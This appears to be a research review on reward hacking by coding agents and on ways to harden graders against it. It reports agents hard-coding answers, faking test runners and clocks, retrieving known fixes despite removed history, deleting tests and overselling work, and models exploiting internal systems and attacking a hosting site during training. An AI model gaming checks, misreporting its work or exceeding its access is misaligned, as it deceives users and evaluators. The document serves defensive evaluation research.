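Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, testing four pairs of open-weight models in which the second model was the first one after further training, mainly with reinforcement learning. The second model gamed more in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. On average, the rate rose by 301% in coding settings and by 43% elsewhere. A larger rise in coding would be expected if the habit comes from training, because these models' reinforcement learning included a lot of code and mathematics. The coding figure needs some caution, though, because the models without the further training sometimes made too little progress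 on a complicated task to reach the point where they could game it.

These comparisons show that gaming rises with reinforcement learning, but they don't show that the training rewarded gaming. Showing that requires watching a model during training, as the Qwen team did in its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). The team trained a model on repair tasks from GitHub after removing the links to the online projects and all later versions of the code. Late in training, without having been shown how, the agent began to retrieve the developers' fixes by restoring the missing links with ordinary version-control commands or downloading the projects again.

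In a second run, the team blocked any command that combined a project's web address with a tool for network access, and told the agent that the action was forbidden. Team members read the records of that run and found that such gaming had practically disappeared. The model still improved, and the average length of its attempts grew from 50 turns to 130. The two runs had the same kind of tasks and the same reward for passing tests, but only the first let a retrieved fix earn that reward. Comparing them therefore gives more direct evidence about training than comparing finished models does. The team's later experiment with a monitor, which counted flagged passes, supports the same conclusion.

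A small share of cheating examples in training data may be enough to start gaming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from *Countdown-Code* (2026) in which 1% of the data a model first learned to imitate were cheating examples, and this led to severe gaming once reinforcement learning began. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on what o3 does when the user's instructions conflict with the grader's preferences. The model favoured the grader's preferences, and more strongly as training went on.

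Models can learn shortcuts without reinforcement learning. Rogero gives the example of models trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia. They relied partly on recognising which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more cases, and did much worse on scans from other hospitals.

### When learned gaming spreads

In 2025, Anthropic studied what else a model learns when training rewards gaming. According to Rogero, models that learned to game their training tasks also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although no one had trained them to do so. Anthropic then trained the models on human ratings, which removed the misconduct in casual conversation but not in more complex tasks.

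Anthropic got better results by telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The idea is that rewarding a model for gaming against its instructions teaches it to ignore instructions, and that giving it permission avoids this. One training prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes the instruction to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and the explanation that doing so is helpful because it reveals weak tests.

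*Countdown-Code* shows how sharply behaviour can depend on such a prompt. Two small Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly every training task while their prompt hinted at it, but almost stopped when the researchers removed the hint. This is encouraging for anyone who can't close every loophole in a training run, but it also means the models have become expert at gaming and refrain only without a cue. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why the technique works, that later research has found gaps in it, and that Anthropic recommends it only alongside other defences.

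In a more alarming case, recounted by Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software-management system during training for over two months without the company noticing. They first used the system to pass messages to one another and later had administrator control of it. OpenAI found out when the system crashed in early July 2026, then closed the holes and continued training. Days later the models found a new way in, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been set. Rogero argues that the training had been reinforcing this behavior all along. That is plausible, but we can't tell how much the training contributed from one incident with no comparison run.

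### Do stronger models game more?

The two studies most often cited on this question seem to contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results in stronger models, while an audit by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found more shortcuts in newer models.

*SpecBench* consists of 30 programs for agents to build from scratch, from a small data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees tests of each feature separately. Held-out tests then use several features together, in ways that the written specification already requires. Zhao and colleagues define the reward-hacking gap as

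$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{held-out}}$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests that the finished program passes. Nearly every agent passed almost all of the visible tests, so the differences between them came from the held-out ones. Models with higher scores on a general-knowledge test had smaller gaps. Longer programs had larger gaps. The gap that only one run in ten exceeded grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though program length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

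Despite its name, this gap also includes ordinary programming mistakes. Suppose an agent builds a date library, and the visible tests separately check `is_leap` and a function that adds days to a date. The agent writes a correct `is_leap` but forgets to call it when adding days. Its code passes both visible tests but fails a held-out test that adds a day to 28 February 2000.

Most gaps Zhao and colleagues examined were of this kind. For a database task, one agent wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering tables. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the parts couldn't share information. Deliberate exploits were rare. In the most striking one, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and looked them up. Its program passed 97%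 of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

The software that managed the agent's attempts was partly responsible for the fake compiler. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. The software kept the lookup table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests.

If most of the gap is honest failure, a smaller gap in stronger models mainly means that they write better programs, and doesn't show that they are less inclined to game tests. The results of showing the agents tests of combined features are consistent with this reading. Those tests cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others, probably because the programs were hard to get right.

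Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor used a model to review the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out, most often by finding the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web. Cursor then removed the project history and blocked internet access except for package downloads. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

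The same pattern appeared on SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model, at its highest effort setting where it has one | Open access | Closed access | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

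Opus 4.8 scores almost 15 points higher than Opus 4.6 with open access, but only 6 points higher with closed access. The newer Claude model is better at repairing code, but more than half of its apparent progress on this benchmark disappears when it can't look up the answers.

A model that retrieves a fix may still be able to solve the task itself. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 retrieved fixes in 63% of its successes, which account for about 55 points of its score, but it lost only 14 points when Cursor blocked access to them. It could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without help, much like the model that Dan and colleagues tested. Since a copied fix is often correct, the audit also shows little about wrong code.

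We can't tell whether capability or training caused the rise from Opus 4.6 to 4.8, because Anthropic changed both. A useful comparison is GPT-5.5, which lost slightly less than GPT-5.4. Jain notes that attempts to cheat also increased when the instructions told a model to keep working without stopping, which fits the finding that permission to stop reduces gaming.

Neither study settles whether stronger models are more inclined to game tests. *ImpossibleBench* comes closer because it counts only passes that break the instructions. Its more capable models generally gamed more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 gamed less than the older Sonnet 3.7. In Thaman's results, o3 completed 87.9% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5%, but o3 had an exploit rate of 11.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of zero. Capability determines which exploits a model can carry out, but models of similar ability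 can differ widely in how often they use them, and that difference is easier to explain by training.

### Hard tasks

Task difficulty predicts gaming better than model capability does. Thaman made each task harder by adding data, decoys and tighter limits, but left the same shortcuts available. An honest solution then typically took 23 steps instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all seven models in the table above, including the two Claude models that hadn't gamed any standard task. For each of those two alone, the rise could be chance. Impossible tasks are the extreme case because they have no honest solution.

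Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating*, tested nine newer models on 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui picked tasks that models solved on some attempts and failed on others. Each model tried each task three times. The models could read the code and propose a fix but couldn't edit anything. They had no network access, and Gui had removed all later versions of the code, so they couldn't look up the answer.

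Nearly every model searched for a copy of the fix anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. They looked first for later commits, then for deleted objects in the version-control system's storage, and finally for other copies of the source on the machine. On one Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the stored history. It found nothing and returned to the task. No model searched during two of the tasks, one that asked only for a corrected email address and one that asked only for a missing file-type label.

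Gui flagged searches by MiniMax M3.1 Flash on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, but flagged searches by Kimi K2.7 Code on only one. That task involved a fault in the build system, and Gui accepts that looking through installed packages is part of the job there. Some of the other flagged searches may be innocent too, since the most serious category includes listing the machine's source directories, which an engineer might do for many reasons.

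Gui concludes that agents learned to search for answers as a shortcut, in training environments where the answers were exposed. Agents kept searching even where it could not work, and different models used similar sequences of commands, which is what such training would produce. But Gui observed only finished models, so this remains an interpretation. Benchmark builders are now closing these leaks. Gui mentions SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a version of SWE-Bench Pro with leftover history, hidden tests and other traces of the answer removed.

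Claude Opus 4.8 made no suspicious searches in Gui's experiment, and Gui infers that earlier problems with Claude models have been resolved. That is hard to accept, because Cursor's audit found that the same model looked up most of its successful fixes. The two set-ups differed in their instructions, tools and tasks, and Cursor's agent had open network access that let it look things up successfully. A model's low rate of gaming in one environment is therefore poor evidence of its rate in another.

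### Ordinary use

Most of these rates come from tasks designed to tempt an agent, or from benchmarks whose answers are online. Agents have fewer such opportunities to game tests in ordinary work, where the user usually wants working code. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from staff at Transluce, the AI research organisation that ran the study.

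A language model judged each session for two kinds of misconduct. Overselling means making the work sound more complete or better checked than it is. Monitor evasion means weakening tests, reviews or other checks without the user's permission. The judge rated a case severe if it was blatant and persistent, or if it had serious consequences such as putting unreviewed code into a live product.

| Source of sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
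|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Transluce staff | 0.0% | 0.1% |

In one session, a user asked an agent to convert a set of tests. The agent deleted one that kept failing, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and reported that it had converted the tests. Other agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test, then disabled it without telling the user.

These categories overlap with gaming tests but aren't the same. An agent that merges its own pull request without permission evades review even if every test is sound. An agent that special-cases a tested input may do neither of the things Zhang measured. The percentages also leave out milder cases. The large difference between the two sources probably reflects their different users, tasks and models, and Zhang warns against comparing models because each was used in a different set of sessions. Severe misconduct of each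 kind occurred in about one public session in fifty, far below the rates in *ImpossibleBench* or *BAITBENCH*. A company whose developers run a thousand sessions a day would still see about twenty severe cases of each kind daily if its sessions resembled the public ones, and almost none if they resembled Transluce's.

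## Whether graders can be made hard to game

An agent can fool the leap-year grader by editing a test, by replacing the program that runs the tests, or by writing Patch B. No single defence stops all three. For example, restoring the test files doesn't stop Patch B, and a fake test runner can still report a pass after evaluators add a test for 2400. Evaluators therefore combine defences, most of which take people's time or reject some legitimate patches.

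### Moving the grader out of reach

Restoring the original test files before grading, as SWE-bench does, takes almost no effort and undoes any edits to those files. But it leaves the program that runs the tests unprotected, and it can cause a correct patch to fail if the restored files conflict with tests the agent added.

A stricter defence is to run the grader in an environment the agent has never had access to. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automate this for command-line tasks in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They run the reference solution once and record where it creates or changes files. They then copy only the files in those locations from the agent's machine to a fresh sandbox and run the grader there. A fake test runner installed elsewhere on the agent's machine is not copied.

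They then told Claude Opus 5 to get full marks on 102 tasks from the benchmark Terminal Bench without doing the work. It succeeded in 69.9% of attempts against the original graders and 30.1% after the separation. When they also described published exploits to it, it succeeded in 95.4% of attempts before the separation and 18.3% after. Honest attempts passed about as often after the separation as before. But an attacker that could read the grader's code still succeeded 96.1% of the time, because it could target what the grader checks without attacking the system around it.

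The separation also depends on which files are copied into the sandbox. In one Astropy task, the project's whole folder was copied, including the agent's own test files, which could replace the genuine ones.

Evaluators also have to keep agents from finding the answers. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends removing version histories and other files that reveal the solution. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, which prevents the look-ups that inflated scores in Cursor's audit. However, this also prevents agents from installing packages, which was their most common use of the internet in CAISI's tests. For cybersecurity tasks, CAISI lets agents install packages and access approved sites.

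### Holding tests back

An agent can't special-case an input it doesn't know about. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured how much held-out tests help and compared them with two other ways of detecting gaming. They gave 154 hard programming problems to each of three agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They secretly held out a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the remaining test cases and the script that ran them, and it could edit both.

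Fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven were gamed, mostly by hard-coding answers. Four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The other three were heuristics, which the team counted separately from gaming because they involve some attempt at the problem. For example, one heuristic elsewhere in the data solved small inputs by brute force and printed 0 for anything larger.

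Ten of the held-out tests' fourteen alarms were useful, which is respectable, but the tests added little because a model that read the code was better at detecting gamed solutions. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 was right every time it judged a solution honest that had failed only held-out tests. The held-out tests also had the same gaps as the visible ones, since both came from the same suite. Three of Claude's heuristics passed every test because the suite had too few of the inputs on which they fail. Some gamed solutions also failed visible tests, so comparing visible and held-out results didn't single them out.

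Suppose the leap-year suite tests 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, and the grader hides the last two. Patch B still passes all four. Hiding tests helps against B only if someone writes one for 2400, so NIST suggests that held-out tests check different values from the visible ones. Writing such tests takes someone who can work out the right answers, and a hidden test can easily require something the task never mentioned, as the audits of SWE-bench showed.

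Random held-out tests are still a useful first filter that takes few resources to run. On problems with sound tests, no solution with hard-coded answers passed all the held-out tests. Text hidden in a submission also can't influence the tests the way it might influence a model acting as the grader.

### Watching for edits to the tests

Comparing the test files before and after a run takes even fewer resources. In *EVILGENIE*, this check flagged six runs, all by Gemini. In five of them, the agent deleted the test files after its solution had passed, apparently because it mistook them for its own scratch files. In the sixth, it changed the test script because it suspected a fault in the input and output handling, and it also removed the time limit. Gabor and colleagues counted that edit as gaming. Judging by the original and held-out tests, all six solutions were correct, so the check found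 no wrong code. It also couldn't detect hard-coded answers.

It would catch more where agents tend to edit tests, as Claude models did in *ImpossibleBench*. But in ordinary pull requests, it would flag every contributor who adds a regression test, as Django's rule requires.

### Having a model read the patch

Gabor and colleagues showed their judge models the problem and the final code, but not the tests. Among 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code, people confirmed 12 as gamed. As a judge, GPT-5 missed two of these and wrongly flagged three others. In both misses, the agent had matched a test whose expected answer was wrong, which looked like an honest mistake to a judge that couldn't see the test. People reviewed the flagged solutions but only a sample of the rest, so all the methods may have missed other gamed solutions.

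The programs were short, which made them easy to judge. *ImpossibleBench* found that judges did much worse on SWE-bench tasks than on contest problems. Rajan cites a study in which a model judge recognised malicious patches for SWE-bench Verified with only 55.4% accuracy.

False alarms become a serious problem when gaming is rare. Gabor and colleagues report that in METR's tests, GPT-5 as a judge missed 16.7% of gamed runs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest ones, while the agent gamed 2.3% of runs. At those rates, the judge would catch about 19 of the 23 gamed runs in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 45 honest ones. A person would have to read all 64 flagged runs to find the 19 gamed ones.

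Giving the judge a reference patch helps. GSO, a benchmark in which agents make real software run faster, shows GPT-5 the tests, an expert's patch, the agent's patch and a short rubric, then takes the majority of several verdicts. This judge classified about 30% of attempts as gamed, including 18% that had passed the correctness tests. Most of these missed the benchmark's speed target of 95% of the expert's improvement, but 1% to 5% met it. With these removed, o3 fell from second place on the leaderboard to sixth.

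One flagged patch was for a library that can fetch rows of data much faster if their numbers are consecutive. The expert's patch checked every number, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's checked only the first, middle and last, so a request for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4 returned rows 0 to 4. The tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists, which almost never expose this error. The GSO team tuned its detector by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand, which reduces false alarms but can't show how many gamed patches the detector missed.

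### Reading the transcript

No judge can tell from Patch A whether the agent wrote it or copied it from the project's website. The evidence is in the transcript, the record of what the agent did. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes CAISI's system for reading transcripts:

1. People write a rubric for each benchmark, with examples of what counts as cheating and what doesn't.
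2. Several models each receive the rubric, the transcript, the original score and the intended solution.
3. Each model reports any cheating it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the relevant messages.
4. The system averages their confidence, and CAISI reports cases that average 5 or more.

CAISI began with deliberately overzealous reviewers and refined the rubric by manually checking the cases they flagged. Giving the reviewers the intended solution and writing clearer rules into the agents' instructions made the reviewers more reliable. An earlier rule forbade agents to look up any additional information about a security flaw, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the affected program's source code. The new rule allows that download but forbids looking up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it.

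NIST recommends that evaluators state every rule they intend to enforce and no others. People can discard runs that break the rules by hand if there are few of them, but if violations are common, a model judge can fail those runs automatically. The judge's false alarms then become wrong scores. NIST also asks evaluators to share transcripts and benchmark developers to specify what agents may use. CAISI learned from other groups' transcripts that those groups had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, which CAISI had allowed in its own runs.

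### The hacker-fixer loop

Reading transcripts finds gaming after it has happened. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) used models to look for weaknesses in advance. It first audited 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. Three frontier models tried to pass each task without solving it or seeing the grader's code, and a judge model discarded passes that looked honest. The attacks succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and found no false positives.

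Zeng and colleagues later put the audit's result at 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%), based on the same 3,632 successful attacks. The whole increase is in the Terminal Bench family, so the earlier figure of 16% may be too low.

Many tasks had more than one weakness. One asked for a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. Agents passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process with the expected name, and by replacing the program that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the right three. A grader that blocks any one of these is still open to the other two, so Zhong and colleagues repeat the search after each repair:

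1. A solver model attempts the original task up to four times. The team drops tasks it can't solve, since the solver is needed later to show that honest work still passes.
2. A hacker model reads the grader's code and tries up to three times to pass without doing the task. If every try fails, the loop ends.
3. A fixer model studies the successful attack and changes a copy of the grader to reject it. It can also decide that the attack was really an honest solution and leave the grader alone.
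4. The solver attempts the task honestly against the changed grader. If it passes, the change stays. Otherwise the system discards the change and tells the fixer what failed.
5. The hacker attacks the new grader, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds.

Fixers can also share repairs between tasks that use the same grading code. The 100 KernelBench tasks that the team used all share a grader, which checks that code for graphics processors gives the right answer and then times it against a reference version. A submission could appear infinitely fast by replacing the clock with one that always returned zero. The hacker also found a subtler attack that slowed down the reference version. Before hardening, attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 62% of the time with hints from published exploits and 76% without. Afterwards none succeeded, even though the loop had used the weaker Gemini 3 Flash.

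But the hardened grader also rejected every honest solution. The fixers had blocked a standard function for loading custom code. Most honest solutions need that function, but the reference solution, which the team had used in step 4 instead of a solver model to save computing time, never calls it. Another automated repair relaxed the checks that caused the problem, after which 98% of Gemini's honest attempts passed and the attacks still failed.

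On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, where a model did act as solver, the loop cut unhinted attacks from 39.2% to 16.7% and hinted ones from 50% to 39%, but honest passes also fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. One task asked agents to repair a faulty statistical program, and the fixer required the program's internal calculations to match a reference. This stopped agents that only pretended the program had finished calculating, but it also rejected honest repairs that used a slightly different formula.

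### Fewer false passes without losing honest ones

Zeng and colleagues combined the loop with their separate sandbox and added more safeguards for honest solutions. Each repair must pass three checks. A reviewer model rejects the repair if it changes what the task asks for, the system reruns a stored collection of honest solutions, and a fresh solver that has seen neither the reference solution nor the grader attempts the task. The hardening model was GPT-5.6 Luna, and the table gives results for Claude Opus 5, a stronger model.

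| Terminal Bench grader | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published exploits | Attacks by a model that can read the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| After 15 rounds, without the added safeguards | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

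Most of the fall to 12.1% came from the sandbox, and most of the rest from the first two rounds. Without the safeguards, the grader was somewhat harder to attack but rejected far more honest work. In one task, a proposed repair to the grader accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected the fresh solver's solution, because the sandbox no longer received a file that solution needed.

The Astropy task shows why repeated rounds matter. The loop first stopped copying the agent's tests and wrote its own. The hacker then disabled the comparison function those tests relied on, so the fixer wrote a replacement, which the hacker overwrote. Later attacks faked answers for the tested cases, skipped tests and ended the run early. A grader repaired only once, after up to 15 attacks had been collected, still left the comparison function open to attack. When Opus 5 could read the grader, it beat that version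 in all three tries but failed all three against the version from the full loop.

The 12.1% is a rate per attempt. Opus 5 beat the grader on 17.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, and a training run would usually make many more. Results also varied between benchmarks. On SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, unhinted attacks still succeeded 35.1% of the time after hardening. The high rates for attackers that can read the grader matter too, because many benchmarks publish their grading code. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether training on the hardened tasks reduces gaming.

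Changing the grader can't help if cheating leaves the same traces as honest work. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the container, the result looks exactly the same as ordinary deletion.

### New tests need testing too

The loop's fixer can change any part of the grader, but for repair benchmarks it usually adds a test. Most of the tests that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in Rajan's repair experiment were faulty. Of the 105 with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Faults in a sample of these included wrong import paths, a repeated argument and an assertion that the function does the opposite of what its documentation says.

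The model judge had been wrong about half the time, and discarding those tests made it only somewhat more reliable. In the runs that discarded them, 16 of its 42 checkable approvals were still wrong, because the tests also passed on the wrong patch. Even then, execution confirmed at most two of the eight tasks as repaired. That count is partly unfair to the method, because a file mix-up made most of the new tests target different wrong patches from the ones used to score them.

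Rajan accepted later repairs only if the new test passed on the reference patch and failed on the wrong one. Models wrote tests that met this rule for 290 of 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith's training data, and for all 23 SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks whose original tests Rajan had gamed. The new tests for DeepSWE also caught patches they weren't written to catch. When Rajan ran them on 437 passing patches from the DeepSWE leaderboard, they rejected the 12 that models had already judged wrong and 19 that nobody had reviewed. The procedure is cheap where a reference patch exists. Auditing 400 training attempts from Open-SWE-Traces cost $2.51.

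Checking a test against one correct patch isn't enough, as KernelBench's hardened grader showed. Suppose a model proposes four new tests to catch Patch B, and there is also a second correct patch that calls the leap-year function in Python's standard library.

| Proposed test | Patch A | Library patch | Patch B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2400 is a leap year | passes | passes | fails | Keep |
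| 2100 is a leap year | fails | fails | fails | Discard, the expected answer is wrong |
| 2023 is not a leap year | passes | passes | passes | Doesn't catch B |
| The function's code contains `year % 400` | passes | fails | fails | Discard, it demands one particular fix |

The last test would look as good as the first if both were run only on Patch A and Patch B. So a new test should be run against several correct patches that work in different ways, as well as against known wrong ones.

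### Variants of a crashing input

For security faults, a computer can generate many of the extra inputs. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 213 repair tasks in C and C++, choosing faults whose cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report. Agents often add a check where the program crashes without fixing the cause. The team moved each fault into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that agents could not rely on remembered fixes.

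The extra inputs come from fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically altered inputs. One fuzzer follows the path of the original crash and then branches off, and a second explores more widely. The team runs each input on the faulty program and on a version with the reference patch. Inputs that crash only the faulty program become variants of the reported crash, and inputs that crash neither become benign inputs. The first fuzzer typically finds 33 new variants per fault and the second finds 4.

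A patch must stop every variant from crashing the program. On the benign inputs, it must cause no new memory errors and produce the same output as the reference patch. It must also pass every project test that the reference patch passes.

| Agent | Stops the reported crash | Stops all the variants | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
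| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash solves slightly more tasks than GPT-5, but checking only the reported crash would put GPT-5 far ahead. Testing variants of the crash reveals fixes that are too narrow, and benign inputs are used to detect fixes that remove working features. In one such destructive fix, an agent called Buttercup stopped a crash in the network tool nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information from encrypted connections.

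Without the comparison of outputs, the agents' measured solve rate would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. This comparison could in principle reject valid patches that behave differently from the reference, but when Shen and colleagues reviewed the 18 Codex patches that failed only this check, all 18 were wrong. Of the Codex patches that passed every check, 7.1% still left part of the cause unfixed. The main drawback is the human work required, since the team checked and cleaned up every reference patch by hand.

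### Comparing a patch with the old program

A maintainer who has just received a crash report has no reference patch to supply the right outputs. Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DEEPDIFF*, use the faulty program instead. If an input doesn't crash the faulty program, they assume the program handled that input correctly and flag any patch that changes that behaviour.

Their example is a fault in OpenSC, a smart-card library, where a name could select a position outside a table. A wrong patch stops the crash by rejecting every name the program can read, yet it builds and passes the project's tests. Given a valid name, the original program creates a file and the patched one doesn't, so testing with one valid name exposes the mistake.

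Sarker and Lahiri tested the method on 134 correct patches and 251 wrong ones. The wrong patches were made by introducing small errors into developers' fixes, and all of them stopped the reported crash. Running the patched program on benign inputs and looking only for new crashes or build failures caught 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing the patched program's behaviour with the unpatched program's caught 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct patches. If half of all incoming patches were wrong, about 78% of the patches flagged by this comparison would be wrong, as would about 31% of those it didn't flag.

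The inputs matter as much as the comparison. When Sarker and Lahiri made benign inputs by altering the crashing input, the method caught only 10% of wrong patches. It reached 64% with inputs that a model designed after reading the code and predicting where the two versions would differ. Without running any code, those predictions caught 79%, with 19% false alarms. Reading the code may have worked so well because each patch was small and confined to one function, so a large repair would be a harder test.

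Some false alarms come from flaws in the comparison. It records the values that the affected function writes to its variables, so renaming a variable can trigger a false alarm. Others come from changes the developers intended. Another OpenSC fix, for example, made the library return an error where the old version had carried on without crashing. A flag is therefore a reason to look at the patch, and the reviewer can start from the input that triggered it.

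The method suits crashes because a crash shows which of the old program's results are wrong. The leap-year function never crashes. Comparing each patch with the old function for every year from 1601 to 2600 gives these differences:

| Patch | Years with a new answer | What a reviewer with a calendar would find |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 2000 and 2400 | Both changes are right |
| Patch B | 2000 | The change is right, and nothing points to 2400 |
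| Patch C | All ten century years | Eight of the ten changes are wrong |

If the comparison were used automatically, it would flag the correct patch for changing 2400. With a reviewer, it exposes the damage done by Patch C but still misses Patch B, because it shows only what a patch has changed and B leaves an old mistake as it was.

### Repairs without a reference patch

Several of these defences need only the old code and the new patch, so any project can use them. Running the tests in a clean copy exposes altered results and packages that exist only on the agent's machine. A useful new test must fail on the old code, so the old code can serve as a known wrong patch. So can attempts that a reviewer has rejected.

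Variants of a crashing input are harder to use without a reference patch. A maintainer can collect inputs that crash the old program and require the patch to handle them all, but some may crash it because of a different fault. *PATCHBENCH* uses the reference patch to filter those out. Without that filter, a correct patch may fail because of a bug it was never meant to fix, so someone has to check whether any crashes that remain after the patch have the same cause as the original.

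A maintainer's biggest disadvantage is having no known correct patch. Without one, the maintainer can't automatically detect a test that is too strict or expects the wrong answer, and 65 of Rajan's 105 tests had one of these faults. Once the project merges a fix, it can use that fix as a reference to check the regression test for later patches, but this comes too late to help judge the merged patch itself.

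The full hacker-fixer loop needs a task that a solver can already complete, and it may take many rounds of attacks and repairs. That is reasonable for a benchmark or training task that agents will attempt thousands of times, but excessive for an everyday bug that somebody needs to fix once.
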